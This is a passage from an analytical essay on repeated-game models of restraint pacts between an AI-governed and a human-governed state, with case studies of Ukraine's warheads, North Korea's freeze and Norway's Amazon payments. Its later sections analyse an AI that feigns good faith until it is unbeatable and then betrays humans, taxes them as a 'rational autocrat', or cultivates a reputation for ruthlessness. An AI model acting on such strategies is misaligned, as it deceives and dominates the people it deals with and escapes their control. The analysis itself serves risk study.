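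According to Thomas and Worrall's 2014 paper, the swings arise because the agent in this model can also run away with part of whatever the principal pays it. An agent that expects little from the years ahead has little to lose, so it is close to cheating. Offering it cash doesn't help much, because it could run away with some of that too. The principal therefore asks for less now and promises a good future.

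When the good years arrive, the agent has a lot to lose and is no longer tempted to defect. The principal now owes it a lot, and because the agent is impatient, the cheapest way to settle the debt is a large immediate payment followed by poor terms. Once the agent has taken the payment, it again expects little from the future, and the principal has to start making promises again.

The 2014 version adds that the swings persist only if the two pressures conflict strongly. If one dominates, or if the agent is the more patient side and both pressures point the same way, the contract stabilizes. The results of Ray and of Lehrer and Pauzner are limiting cases of the model.

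Other models with unequal patience also produce terms that change over time. *Relational Incentive Contracts with Hidden Action and Unequal Discounting* (Chou, Itoh and Chen, 2018) finds that the best contract may vary over time even when the agent has no private information and no limit on its liability. In *Of Restarts and Shutdowns* (Krasikov, Lamba and Mettral, 2018), the agent has private information, and the contract restarts the same cycle after each favourable shock, regardless of what happened before.

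Human politicians would find it hard to defend a treaty that alternated between generous and lean phases. A government that took office in a lean phase would have to keep the pact after its predecessor had spent the money.

The swings are avoidable if H never holds A's money when it decides whether to seize what it can. *Expropriation Risk and Technology* (Opp, 2008) models a company that runs a project, such as a mine, under an impatient government that can seize the whole output. The government would seize the same amount whatever payment the company had planned, so a larger planned payment doesn't make seizure more tempting. The terms settle at a constant level. A government that bargained badly at the outset gets nothing for a while before the regular payments begin, while one that bargained well gets a large sum at the start, followed by the regular payments.

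In the running example, A pays H 1.2 at the end of each year, only after seeing a full year of restraint. Paying a flat 1.2 every year is the cheapest schedule that keeps H loyal. A could pay it earlier in several ways, which have very different effects.

### A gift, an advance and a bonus

The following calculations apply the restraint game to these alternatives and are illustrations, not published results. As before, any breach, including a missed payment, leads to permanent mutual grabbing.

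Suppose A gives H 10 units on the day they sign, with no conditions attached. H can still either hold back and get 3 a year or grab and average 4.2. Because it keeps the 10 in both cases, it grabs, and it would do the same if the gift were 100.

An exception is a gift that makes grabbing less valuable. If H wants the contested resource because it is short of energy, a power station might reduce T for H. If T fell from 5 to 3.5, H would be just barely willing to hold back without any payment. A large sum of money could also work for a government desperate for funds, but only if that desperation was what made grabbing tempting.

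A could instead attach a condition and pay H at the start of every year in which H has not yet grabbed. Call the payment b. Once H has this year's money, holding back gives it 3 this year and 3 + b in later years, while grabbing gives it 5 this year and 1 afterwards. It holds back if

3 + δ_H b ≥ 4.2,

so b must be at least 1.2/0.2 = 6. H has already pocketed this year's payment, so only next year's can influence it, and it values next year's at a fifth. A would be left with −3 a year. The most A would pay in advance is about 1.9, since beyond that it would rather grab. For advance payment to work, H's discount factor would have to be at least about 0.34. When A pays after each year's restraint, 0.05 is enough.

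*Profit-Sharing vs Price-Fixing Collusion with Heterogeneous Firms* (Hattori, 2021) finds a similar effect in a cartel of two firms with unequal costs. The low-cost firm serves the whole market at its monopoly price and pays the high-cost firm to stay out. If it pays at the end of each period, it can cheat by keeping the money, and the high-cost firm can cheat by undercutting it. If it pays before they set prices, it has no reason to withhold the money, because the high-cost firm would respond at once by competing. But the high-cost firm then has more reason to cheat, because it can take the payment and still undercut.

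The size of the effect depends on the market. In a market of size 20 in Hattori's notation, with the two firms' unit costs 1 above and 1 below the average, payment at the end requires a discount factor of at least 0.5 from the low-cost firm and about 0.6 from the high-cost firm. Advance payment removes the low-cost firm's requirement and raises the high-cost firm's to about 0.71. It therefore suits a pact in which the payer is more likely to cheat. Between A and H, it raises the requirement for H, the less patient side, although payment at the end requires H to trust A to pay.

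The remaining option is a signing bonus that A pays only after H has held back for the first year, followed by the usual 1.2 every year. A can afford a very large bonus, because one bad year matters little to it. If the bonus is W, A prefers the pact to an immediate grab as long as

0.05 × (3 − W) + 0.95 × 1.8 ≥ 1.2,

which allows W to be as high as 13.2. H would be delighted, and would hold back for the year. But 1.2 would still be due in every later year, so the 13.2 would have bought only the single year of restraint that 1.2 could have bought.

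The company in Opp's model has a similar limit. The most it can pay the government early is the amount that would leave it just breaking even over the life of the project, and Opp interprets such a payment as a loan. With the parameters from one of Opp's illustrations (a discount factor of 0.8 for the government and 0.9 for the company), the first payment can be nearly six times the regular one. The regular payment is the same however large the first one was.

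### Making an early payment count

A could pay in small tranches. Martimort, Semenov and Stole (2015) consider a seller with hidden high costs who may be tempted to sell large volumes at high prices early and then break the contract, a strategy they call "take-the-money-and-run". They find the buyer can prevent this by postponing payments and letting volumes grow over a transitional period.

If A pays H in advance in six-month tranches and can detect and respond to a breach within six months, the payment H needs falls from 6 a year to about 0.47. Advance payment becomes workable once A's response time is below about eight months. These figures assume that dividing the payment also divides what H can gain from a breach. If H can seize the entire resource at once, weekly payments don't reduce that gain.

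Another approach is a deposit that H loses if it cheats. Opp notes in passing that a government could solve its commitment problem by pledging enough collateral abroad, such as money in a Swiss bank account that goes to the company if the government seizes the project. Suppose H deposits a bond at the start of each year and gets it back at the end if it has shown restraint. A bond of 1.5 is enough to keep H from cheating, and A doesn't need to pay anything.

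A could also put the money up front in a permanent fund that pays H the interest for as long as H holds back. At 5% interest, the fund would need 24 units to pay the required 1.2 a year. This costs A no more than the yearly payments would, and it turns a large early concession into something H can lose. H would probably insist that the money go to charity after a breach, because if it returned to A, A would have a reason to accuse H falsely.

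Both schemes need a custodian whom neither side can rob or pressure and who can tell whether a breach has occurred. Such a custodian would be close to the outside enforcer whose absence created the problem. An AI-governed state might be far more capable than any bank or court that held the deposit.

Payments that depend on A's continued service don't need a custodian. In Opp's model, the company's only protection against expropriation is that it runs the project better than the government could. Bolivia announced that it would take over its gas sector but had to abandon the plan in 2006 for lack of local expertise. Opp also cites Stephen Kobrin's list of 563 expropriations between 1960 and 1979, in which companies in extraction and utilities faced a higher risk than those in manufacturing or trade. This fits the model if foreign companies' technical lead was smaller in extraction and utilities,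 which Opp presumes but does not measure.

A could supply medicines that need regular redesign, or software that stops working without updates, and withhold the redesigns and updates if H grabbed. This protection weakens quickly as H becomes less patient. In a version of Opp's model where output rises with investment to the power 0.6, a government with a discount factor of 0.75 leaves the company alone as long as running the business itself would yield less than about 65% of the efficient profit. At a discount factor of 0.2 the figure is about 9%, so H would have to be almost helpless without A for the threat to deter it. In Opp's model the company always gains from widening its technical lead, so A would also have a reason to keep H from learning how its gifts work.

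A could also pay H to take irreversible steps instead of paying for promises. Suppose H can dismantle equipment and permanently lower its T from 5 to 3.5, which is just low enough for it to hold back without payment. H would otherwise get 4.2 a year, and it would dismantle the equipment for a single payment of 1.5. A then averages about 2.9 a year, compared with 1.8 if it has to pay every year. H's impatience helps A here, because H gives little weight to the later years in which it goes unpaid.

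This remedy assumes that A can verify the step and that H can't quietly undo it. Governments have paid one another to take steps of this kind. It is also the remedy most open to the charge that A is exploiting H's leaders, since a citizen with a discount factor of 0.75 would value the one-off deal at about 3.4 a year and the yearly payments at 4.2. And if H dismantles its means of retaliating as well as its means of grabbing, A loses its own reason for restraint.

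### When early money is worth paying

Early payments are still useful, provided that the yearly payments continue. If bargaining entitles H to more than its minimum, a bigger first payment is the cheapest way to provide the extra, as in the earlier example where 3 in the first year and 1.2 a year afterward replaced a flat 1.5 a year. Opp shows that when several companies with similar technology bid for the same project, the government gets more, and gets it earlier. A human-governed state with something unique to offer could gain the same advantage by having rival AI-governed states bid against each other.

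Research on employment-style contracts offers some support for signing bonuses, but findings differ on who should get them. *Contracting with discretionary bonuses* (2025) finds in simulations that as agents become more impatient, the principal tends to offer a signing bonus to those with modest demands. The principal also has to pay impatient agents more for the same incentive effect. In *Sequential optimal contracting in continuous time* (2024), the principal gains by paying an impatient agent sooner if its demands are high, and later if they are low. Both sets of results come from particular numerical examples.

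A large first payment can also bring H into the pact when joining is expensive. If H has to close a programme at a cost of 4 in the first year, A must pay H 5.2 at the end of that year instead of 1.2. This is well under the 13.2 that A can afford.

Early money can also reassure H about A's intentions. Suppose H thinks there is an even chance that A will grab in the first year. To take that risk, H needs 2.2 at the end of the year instead of 1.2. If A turns out to be honest, 1.2 is enough from then on.

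An unconditional gift could also show that A does not plan to grab straight away, even though it leaves H's incentive constraint unchanged. An A that planned to grab in the first year would gain 4 from H's trust, since it would get 5 instead of 1. An honest A expects 1.8 a year from the pact instead of 1, and the extra 0.8 a year is worth 16 to it in total. So a gift of between 4 and 16 would make sense only for an A without such a plan. But a deceiver prepared to wait several years could make a bigger gift and still gain overall, and the signal is weak if A gives something it can copy for almost nothing.

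Front-loading is probably most useful for keeping H from grabbing during a period of unusual temptation. Suppose H could get 9 by grabbing in the first year, perhaps because nobody has yet secured the richest deposits, and T returns to 5 afterwards. A payment of 5.2 at the end of that year would keep H loyal. Opp's company also has to pay more in good years, as Ortner's cartel leader does in booms. Opp compares the company's position to that of someone who has sold a call option, which costs the seller most when prices are high.

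A would rather make this payment than grab, even if it faces the same temptation as H, as long as the gain from grabbing alone in that year is no more than 11. Above that, H needs a larger payment than A is willing to make, and the two sides would have to shorten the dangerous period or find a way to watch each other more closely until it had passed.

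## Three cases in which states were paid to hold back

Governments have often paid one another to hold back, on very different schedules. In the 1990s Ukraine gave up the nuclear warheads on its territory while Russia sent it reactor fuel in return. North Korea froze its plutonium programme in exchange for yearly shipments of fuel oil and the promise of two reactors later. Norway pays Brazil after satellites show that loggers and farmers have cleared less of the Amazon.

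These cases illustrate the timing problem but can't test the theory. Nobody measured how steeply any of these governments discounted the future, and humans ran all of them. The cases also differ in too many other ways for anyone to isolate the effect of timing.

### Ukraine's warheads

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, it left about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads and some 2,500 shorter-range tactical ones in Ukraine. Steven Pifer, a former American ambassador to Kyiv, describes what happened to them in *The Trilateral Process* (2011). Russia had all the tactical warheads back by mid-1992, before the two countries had agreed on any payment for them. When Ukraine later asked for compensation, Russia refused. Russia gave way in January 1994, after Ukraine had made compensation for the tactical warheads a condition of handing over the strategic ones, and soon agreed to write off $400–520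 million of Ukraine's energy debt.

For the strategic warheads, Russia and Ukraine delivered in parallel. Under the *January 14 Trilateral Statement* (1994), which Bill Clinton, Boris Yeltsin and Leonid Kravchuk signed in Moscow, Russia would supply fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium within ten months, and Ukraine would send Russia at least 200 warheads in the same period. Those warheads were about a tenth of Ukraine's strategic arsenal, so neither side had to trust the other with much at first. Russia's atomic ministry couldn't afford to start making the fuel, so the United States advanced $60 million, to be deducted from what it would owe Russia under a separate uranium contract.

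In February 1994 Ukrainian and Russian officials agreed on monthly schedules for the warheads and the fuel. The first 60 warheads left in March, and by April fuel was arriving, after Ukraine complained that Russia was slow. Filatov (2019), in *The Lost Nuclear Missile Shield of Ukraine*, recounts a meeting in January 1996 at which the Russian defence minister said that 26% of the warheads still had to be shipped and acknowledged problems with the fuel. In May a disagreement over the debt write-off threatened to stop the last shipments. Ukraine could still bargain because it had warheads left to withhold. The two governments settled the disagreement, and the final trains left on 31 May, a day before the deadline.

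Ukrainian experts monitored the dismantling in Russia, which the Russian military regarded as a nearly unprecedented concession. Skipalskiy, a Ukrainian officer at the time, told the broadcaster RFE/RL that Russia had not let Ukrainian observers oversee the earlier removal of the tactical warheads.

The United States also brought forward its payments. At first it would not release money for dismantling missiles until Ukraine's parliament had approved the relevant treaties. In June 1993 it offered to start paying as soon as Ukraine began taking warheads off its missiles, and by that summer Ukraine was removing them from 20 of the older ones. In the 1994 statement, the United States committed at least $175 million to this work. American officials wanted the result to be permanent. Filatov reports that Ukraine considered keeping 64% of its missile silos for civilian use, while the American embassy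 insisted that all 130 silos for one type of missile be destroyed. Ukraine destroyed its last silo in 2001.

Domestic politics nearly stopped the deal more than once. In September 1993 Kravchuk reached an agreement with Yeltsin that collapsed almost immediately, because critics in Kyiv thought he had given up too much for too little. The presidents therefore put the most awkward terms of the 1994 deal, including the June 1996 deadline and Russia's payment for the tactical warheads, in private letters. Kravchuk lost the presidency in July 1994, but the shipments continued under his successor, Leonid Kuchma. The change of government may have mattered less because Ukraine still received fuel for shipping its remaining warheads.

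Besides fuel and money, Ukraine wanted protection. In December 1994 the United States, Russia and Britain signed the Budapest Memorandum, in which they promised to respect Ukraine's borders and refrain from using force against it. American officials deliberately made these promises political rather than legally binding. They spoke of "assurances" because "guarantees" implied a deeper commitment, a distinction that doesn't exist in Ukrainian or Russian.

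Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022. *Budapest Memorandum Myths*, published by CISAC, a Stanford research centre, calls this a gross violation of the memorandum. Ukraine had received the fuel at roughly the same pace as it gave up its warheads, but the security promise had no end date, and after June 1996 Ukraine had no warheads left to withhold if Russia broke it.

Analysts disagree about whether the warheads would have protected Ukraine. Pifer points out that many were near the end of their service life, that Ukraine could hardly afford to maintain them, and that keeping them might have made it a pariah. The National Security Archive's *The Budapest Memorandum 1994 After 30 Years* (2024) also describes the warheads as deteriorating. Russia had removed the firing devices from the warheads in storage, although American officials thought Ukraine might be able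 to gain control over launching its missiles. If this view is right, Ukraine might have given up the warheads without being paid, though perhaps more slowly.

Persuasion's *When the West Defanged Ukraine* gives a less flattering account, in which Ukrainian leaders doubted the value of the assurances and Western officials pressed ahead anyway. The two accounts are compatible, because a government can have good reasons to give up an asset that is losing value and still get too little in return.

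### North Korea's freeze

The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework in October 1994. North Korea agreed to freeze its graphite-moderated reactors and related facilities, including a plant at Yongbyon that could extract plutonium. In return, the United States would arrange for an international consortium to build two light-water reactors, which are less useful for making weapons, by a target date of 2003. Until the first was complete, North Korea would receive heavy fuel oil to replace the energy it had given up.

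Oil deliveries were to begin within three months and reach 500,000 tons a year. For 1995, the Congressional Research Service (2002), which advises the US Congress, reports 50,000 tons, while NTI, a non-profit group that works on nuclear security, reports 150,000 tons by October. At the full rate, deliveries from 1996 to 2002 would have totaled about 3.5 million tons, but shipments often ran late.

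The agreement left the steps that were hard to undo until last. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-North Korea Nuclear Accord of October 1994*, North Korea would freeze its programme first, later let inspectors account for all its nuclear material, and dismantle its reactors only after that. In the meantime it kept the reactors, the plant and any plutonium it had already extracted. American intelligence thought North Korea had probably built at least one weapon.

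The yearly oil resembles the conditional payment in the running example, except that the consortium could withhold it only for breaches that somebody detected. The reactors were a back-loaded reward. A reward due in nine years keeps 63% of its value at a discount factor of 0.95, about 8% at 0.75, and practically nothing at 0.2. If North Korea's leaders had been as impatient as H, the reactors would have given them no reason to hold back in 1994.

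But North Korea's leaders had no elections to lose, and Kim Jong Il, who had just succeeded his father, ruled until he died in 2011. American policy did change with elections. Congress had to approve money for the deal, and the Republicans, many of whom disliked it, won control of Congress less than three weeks after the signing. George W. Bush, who was much more sceptical of the deal than Clinton, became president in 2001. If impatience weakened the deal, it may have been the impatience of the United States, which was paying.

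The freeze lasted eight years. In October 2002 American officials accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, another route to a bomb, which inspectors at the frozen sites couldn't see. The consortium stopped the oil shipments that winter. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and restarted its reactor soon afterwards. It tested a nuclear device in 2006, and the consortium never finished either of the light-water reactors.

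Each side had grounds to accuse the other of breaking the deal. North Korea's enrichment work, which probably began in the 1990s, defeated the purpose of the freeze. The consortium was years behind schedule and did not pour the first concrete for the reactors until August 2002. The United States had also been slow to lift sanctions and improve relations.

Another explanation is that North Korea wanted nuclear weapons mainly to protect itself. The deal included an American assurance against nuclear attack, but in January 2002 Bush called North Korea part of an "axis of evil", and a government that feared invasion might have wanted a bomb even if the oil always arrived on time. North Korea may also never have intended to give up its programme. Outsiders couldn't have told this from the freeze, because in the early years it required only steps that North Korea could reverse.

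The payments did keep the Yongbyon reactor from making new plutonium for eight years, and the oil cost much less than a war would have. A short-sighted payer might have considered that enough.

### Norway and the Amazon

Brazil set up the Amazon Fund in 2008 to collect donations for preventing, monitoring and combating deforestation. Norway ties its contributions to measured reductions in deforestation, and Brazil's state development bank manages the money. According to Agência Brasil's *Adversária em campo, Noruega é parceira de ações ambientais do Brasil* (2026), Norway supplied R$3.8 billion of the R$4.9 billion the fund received between 2009 and 2025.

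Payment after results avoids rewarding a government that doesn't perform, but the money arrives late. MercoPress reported that Norway would pay $70 million for lower deforestation in 2017, although by then it was already worried about a newer surge. Norway also promised $50 million in December 2023, but the two sides didn't sign the contract until the following June (Rodrigues 2024, *Norway allocates additional $50 mi to Amazon Fund*). A president near the end of a term may therefore do the unpopular work of stopping loggers while a successor receives the money.

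Jair Bolsonaro became president in January 2019 and abolished the fund's board, in breach of the agreement with Norway. Norway then withheld a transfer of about R$133 million, according to Estado de Minas' *Noruega anuncia R$ 350 milhões para o Fundo Amazônia* (2026). E24's *Brasil og Norge bekrefter regnskogssamarbeidet* reports that a much larger sum already in the fund, 5.2 billion Norwegian kroner (roughly R$2 billion), was frozen from 2019 and had grown to 6.8 billion with interest by March 2023.

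Bolsonaro's government could probably have kept spending that money if it had left the board in place. It gave up the money, and deforestation rose by 73% during his presidency. In April 2021 Norway's environment minister told Reuters that payments would not resume until Brazil showed it could reduce deforestation (*Brazil must show Amazon protection is working, top donor Norway says*, 2021). They didn't resume while Bolsonaro was in office.

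Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva reopened the Amazon Fund when he returned to Brazil's presidency in January 2023. That December, Norway promised $50 million after deforestation fell by 50%. This was its first new contribution since 2018, according to NICFI, Norway's climate and forest initiative. In November 2024, Norway promised another 670 million kroner after deforestation fell by a further 31% (*Norway to provide NOK 670 million to Brazil following reduction in deforestation*, Norwegian government, 2024).

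Norway made its latest promise to Brazil, of R$350 million, on 9 November 2026, the opening day of the COP31 climate conference. Exame's *No primeiro dia de COP31, Noruega investe R$ 350 mi* (2026) reports that satellites recorded 3,335 square kilometres of clearing in the Amazon between August 2025 and July 2026, the lowest figure in 38 years. Norway will pay only after a final check of the data, which the two countries expect by the end of the year.

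Brazilian politics explains these swings better than Norwegian money does. Clearing rose under one president and fell under the next, though Norway offered both much the same terms. Deforestation had also fallen steeply between 2004 and 2008, before the fund could have had any effect. Correio da Amazônia's *Noruega anuncia doação de R$ 350 milhões ao Fundo Amazônia* puts the emissions avoided in the latest year at 100–140 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, so Norway is paying about R$3 a tonne, well under one US dollar. That seems unlikely to persuade a government that wanted to open up the forest.

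The money may also help by making restraint cheaper for a government that already wants it. The fund has supported more than 2,000 police and firefighting operations, according to Veja's *A nova doação milionária da Noruega ao Fundo Amazônia*. For this purpose, paying early would be better than paying late, since a government needs the money before it can send out patrols.

Norway has since backed a scheme with steadier payments. At the COP30 conference in November 2025 it promised $3 billion over ten years, with conditions, to the Tropical Forest Forever Facility, which Brazil designed. The facility is meant to invest its capital and pay countries each year for forest still standing. This is close to the permanent fund described earlier, which pays H interest for as long as H holds back. Agência Brasil put the facility's capital at $6.8 billion in July 2026, against an initial target of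 $25 billion, so it is not yet clear whether governments value a yearly income enough to protect it.

### How the timing compares

| | Ukraine | North Korea | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| **When payment came** | Fuel in step with warheads; security promises open-ended | Oil every year; reactors at the end | After a measured fall in clearing |
| **Could the state go back?** | No | Yes, within months | Yes, at any time |
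| **Who checked** | Ukrainian monitors watched Russia dismantle the warheads | International inspectors at the frozen sites | Brazilian satellites |
| **What happened** | Handover complete in 1996; Russia broke its promises from 2014 | Collapse in 2002–2003 | Payments stopped in 2019 and resumed after 2023 |

All of the payers could stop paying after a breach, but that didn't always save their money. Russia could have stopped sending fuel if the trains had stopped, and Norway withheld its contributions during Bolsonaro's presidency. The consortium stopped the oil deliveries, but by the time it abandoned the reactors it had spent roughly $1.5 billion on them, most of it from South Korea and Japan. North Korea was to get the reactors last, but the consortium had to pay for them as it built them. A payer that keeps its money can also lose what it was paying for. The forest that disappeared while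 Norway withheld its money will take decades to grow back, if it does. Slow detection added to the losses in North Korea, where the oil deliveries continued for years during the enrichment work.

The state that holds back faces the opposite risk, that the payer will stop paying or break its other promises. It can protect itself by staying able to reverse course. North Korea could restart its reactor within months of losing the oil, which at least made its threat to do so believable. Ukraine could make no such threat once its warheads were gone. It benefited from the parts of the deal that were delivered at the time, but fared badly on the part that depended on Russia's conduct decades later.

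Ukraine completed the irreversible steps it was paid for, but this doesn't show that paying for irreversible steps works better. A state that cares little about what it is giving up will agree to permanent terms more readily and will also be more likely to keep them, so the terms and the outcome may have the same cause. Ukraine had announced in 1990, before anyone offered it fuel, that it intended to become a non-nuclear state, and the 1986 Chornobyl disaster had turned many Ukrainians against nuclear weapons. North Korea may have accepted a freeze because it wasn't willing to accept anything more.

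A pact to leave unclaimed resources alone would most closely resemble the Amazon case. H can't permanently remove the temptation, because the resource is still there the following year, and A can't recover whatever H takes. Paying after results would limit A's spending in a bad year but wouldn't undo the damage. H could follow Ukraine's example only if inspectors could find its means of seizing the resource and H could dismantle them. A sensible H government would also want full payment before dismantling the last of them.

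## Whether the patient side would keep its promises

In the running example, A's patience is enough to make it keep the pact only because H can always respond to a grab with one of its own. If an AI-governed state became so strong that the other state could no longer retaliate, it would need some other reason to keep its word.

### Taking a part instead of everything

Thompson looks to the AI's long-term self-interest for a reason it might keep its promises. He describes a superintelligent AI that cares nothing for human welfare, is too strong for humans to punish, and wants something they produce, such as zinc. It could seize everything at once, but people who have lost everything have little reason to go on producing. It could instead take a share every year, like a tax, and leave people enough to make work worthwhile. Thompson draws on the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a dictator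 securely in power has a stake in the country's prosperity.

Let F be what the AI gets in the year of a full seizure, L its yearly levy if it takes only a share, and D the depleted amount it gets in each year after a seizure, with F > L > D. The AI prefers the levy if

δ(F − D) ≥ F − L.

This is the same as the grim-trigger condition, except that nobody has to carry out the punishment. The AI is punished by losing the output that people no longer produce.

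Suppose humans would produce 100 a year if untaxed, and each percentage point of tax lowers their output by 1. The AI collects the most at a rate of 50%, when humans produce 50 and it takes 25. If it seized everything, it would get 50 once and perhaps 10 a year afterwards, so the levy is better for it if its discount factor is above 0.625. An AI as patient as A would get a discounted average of 12 a year from a seizure and so prefers the levy, while one as impatient as H would get 42 and seize everything.

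Humans would keep 25 a year, a quarter of what they could have produced if they were free. That is much better than ruin but falls short of mutual restraint. Thompson calls such an AI a "rational autocrat" and accepts that the same reasoning applies to slavery, where a patient owner would feed and educate enslaved people because they would then produce more.

Humans do better if they can leave an AI's territory. When several equally strong AIs each control a territory, an AI that takes too much from its people loses them, and what they would have produced, to its rivals. A human-governed state that could move its trade from one AI-governed state to another would have similar protection, at least until the AI-governed states agreed to stop competing.

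Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if humans can't impose sanctions, they can't leave, and the AI is impatient. This overstates how much patience protects humans. The AI prefers the levy only because a seizure leaves it worse off in later years. If it could replace the humans with machines and get 60 a year from the same mines, it would not settle for 25 at any discount factor. Thompson replies that the AI's computing power may be worth more on other work, which would make it cheaper to leave the mining to humans. That may be true, but nobody can yet estimate the costs it depends on.

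The levy also protects only what humans produce. An AI could take an unclaimed asteroid without reducing human output, unless people stopped working in protest. So the argument gives A a reason to keep H productive, but much less reason to leave the solar system's resources alone.

Even an AI that humans can punish might get away with small breaches. In Thompson's simplest case, humans impose sanctions only when a theft harms them more than imposing the sanctions would. If punishing A lowered H's payoff by 2, A could take 1.9 at a time without being punished. Grim trigger rules this out by assuming that any breach ends the pact, but a real government might prefer to overlook a minor violation.

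### Paying before the goods exist

Thompson's hardest case is an AI that deals with humans only once and so has no future levies to lose. If humans produce a surplus, it takes everything. Humans can respond by producing only enough to live on, which leaves almost nothing to steal. An AI that wants more has to pay first and wait for the goods.

When the AI pays in advance, it is acting as a lender, so its patience matters. Let B be the value of the goods to the AI, minus what it pays for them, and N what it would get by ignoring humans and using its resources elsewhere. The AI pays in advance if δB ≥ N, where δ is its discount factor over the time between payment and delivery. If B = 10 and delivery takes a year, an AI as patient as A would pay in advance if N were at most 9.5, while one as impatient as H would do so only if N were at most 2.

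The humans also have to keep their side of the deal. In Thompson's model they always do, because the AI would otherwise seize what little they have, and because in the model skipping the work saves them nothing. If the work were hard and the penalty came a year later, an H with a discount factor of 0.2 might well keep the advance and produce nothing. Paying H in advance caused the same problem in the restraint game.

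### A reputation for fairness

An AI might also gain by binding itself to a fixed tax rate, because people who expect to keep more will produce more. If nobody is strong enough to enforce the limit, Thompson's AI can make the limit believable only through its record of keeping promises.

In a 1989 model by Drew Fudenberg and David Levine, a patient player faces a series of short-lived opponents, as in the model of one-year governments. The opponents think there is some chance, however small, that this player always takes a particular action. Fudenberg and Levine showed that, if the player is patient enough, it can build a record of taking that action and secure nearly the payoff it would get by committing to it publicly.

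*Equilibrium Behaviors in Repeated Games* (Li and Pei, 2021) illustrates this with a game in which a government either charges a normal tax or expropriates each year, and citizens decide whether to invest. Suppose an investment costs 0.35 and produces 1, of which the normal tax takes 0.3. Citizens then invest if they think the government is at least 50% likely to charge the normal tax.

Suppose citizens start out believing there is a 1% chance that the government is a kind that never expropriates. Each year that they don't invest and the government charges the normal tax, that probability at least doubles, because they had thought the normal tax less than 50% likely. After six such years it is at least 64%, and from then on they always invest. A government that always charges the normal tax therefore loses at most six years of investment. With a discount factor of 0.95, it is guaranteed at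 least 74% of what it would get if citizens trusted it from the start, and with 0.99, at least 94%. With 0.2, it is guaranteed almost nothing.

This guarantees the government's income but not its good behaviour. Li and Pei work out how often a patient player might depart from the action it would like others to expect. With the numbers above, there is an equilibrium in which citizens invest about 46% of the time and the government expropriates them in half of those cases. The government averages 0.3 a year, the same as if it had always been honest. The citizens know by then that it isn't incorruptible, but they are still willing to invest because they break even on average. Other equilibria are much better for citizens, but this one remains possible however patient the government is.

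A good record also helps A only if H's choice depends on what it expects A to do, as it does when H moves first or when A pays after H has held back.

### A reputation for toughness

The theorem doesn't require the action to be kind. Li and Pei also analyse an established firm that loses money whenever it fights a new competitor. If potential competitors think the firm is likely enough to fight, they stay away, so a patient firm can secure nearly the profit of one known always to fight.

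Whether A would rather seem fair or tough depends on which reputation is worth more to it. Toughness is useless in the restraint game because H can always secure 1 a year. But suppose A had a weapon that could reduce H to −5. A one-year government would then hold back even if A did not, provided it thought A was at least one-sixth likely to carry out the threat. A would get 5 a year from a reputation for ruthlessness, compared with 3 from mutual restraint. A would be entirely predictable, and H would be much worse off as a result.

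Allies could help H resist, but the amount of help matters. Li and Pei find that a small subsidy for new competitors raises the lowest frequency with which the established firm fights them in equilibrium. With a large enough subsidy, competitors enter regardless, and the firm stops fighting. By analogy, modest aid to H might bring more retaliation from A, while generous aid would make A's threats pointless.

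Both results assume opponents who care only about the current round. That assumption fits an H government about to lose office. A government with a longer horizon might put up with a few bad years to avoid giving in to A for decades, so A couldn't count on getting its way.

### Waiting until a breach is safe

The arguments based on the levy and on reputation both depend on the game staying the same from year to year. If A's power is growing, its patience may be a reason to distrust it.

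Suppose that a grab by A today has a 30% chance of giving it permanent superiority, again worth 5 a year, and that otherwise both sides grab from next year on. If A keeps the pact for ten years, it will be strong enough that a grab is certain to succeed. The table shows A's average yearly payoff from each course.

| A's discount factor | Grab now | Keep the pact for ten years, then grab | Keep the pact for ever |
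|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.44 | 3.00 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 2.90 | 3.11 | 3 |
| 0.95 | 2.34 | 4.20 | 3 |
| 0.99 | 2.23 | 4.81 | 3 |

The impatient state grabs immediately and will probably fail, while the patient one behaves perfectly for ten years and then betrays H with no risk. During those ten years, it acts just like a state that means to keep the pact forever, so H can't tell from its good record whether it will. In the tax example, by contrast, citizens learned something from each year of normal taxes because they thought an ordinary government would probably have expropriated.

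This temptation exists at any discount factor, because a grab that is certain to succeed gives A 5 a year instead of 3. Patience only makes A willing to wait until success is certain.

H would probably see the danger. If it knew the year in which A would become unbeatable, the pact would have a known final year and would unravel from the start. If the date were uncertain, H could still keep the pact for a time. Suppose that each year there is a probability h that A becomes unbeatable, after which H gets nothing whether or not it kept the pact. H then keeps the pact as long as δ_H(1 − h) is at least 0.5, so with a discount factor of 0.75, it would tolerate a yearly risk of up to a third. It would tolerate much less if it could delay A's rise by grabbing first.

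Stronger human societies have broken promises to weaker ones. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of European powers that promised Native Americans land by treaty, then drove them off it once the tribes could no longer resist. For the Europeans, this was like the last round of a repeated game, because they had no later retaliation to fear. They mostly kept some other treaties, so superior power doesn't always lead to betrayal, but the weaker side had no way to prevent it.

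### Whether an AI would honour an old promise

The supplement's main argument is about a deal in which humans let a young AI they could still shut down grow into a superintelligence, and in return it promises to spend a large part of the universe's resources on a future that humans would like. *If Anyone Builds It* gives two reasons to expect the AI to break the promise. No one could punish a superintelligence for breaking it, and the AI probably wouldn't value keeping promises for its own sake.

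The first reason is about power and is the most extreme form of the waiting argument. At any discount factor, the AI loses nothing by breaking its word, so making it more patient doesn't help.

The second is about values. Humans often keep promises even when they would gain by cheating. According to the supplement, this is because the benefits of a good reputation come only in the distant future, and a general dislike of cheating evolved more easily than a talent for judging when a reputation matters. Training an AI is a different process and is unlikely to produce the same dislike. Weaker AIs trained to talk like honourable people may keep their deals, but the supplement predicts that they will stop as they become superintelligent, just as few adults feel bound by promises they made at the age of four.

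Nobody has tested this prediction, and developers might learn to give AI systems a more durable sense of obligation. The point about succession is harder to dismiss, because an AI government would presumably replace its systems with newer ones, and its promises would then depend on the values of systems that didn't exist when it made them. Human governments also rely on their successors to keep promises, but those successors are at least human too.

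H would also struggle to tell an AI that will keep its promises from one that won't. The supplement compares this to buying a used car. A working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer, a broken one is worth nothing, and the salesman asks $8,000. A buyer who can't tell whether the car works should pay only if at least 80% of such cars do, so honest salesmen lose sales because dishonest ones exist. Clever salesmen make the buyer's problem worse by selling working cars to mechanics and broken ones to everyone else.

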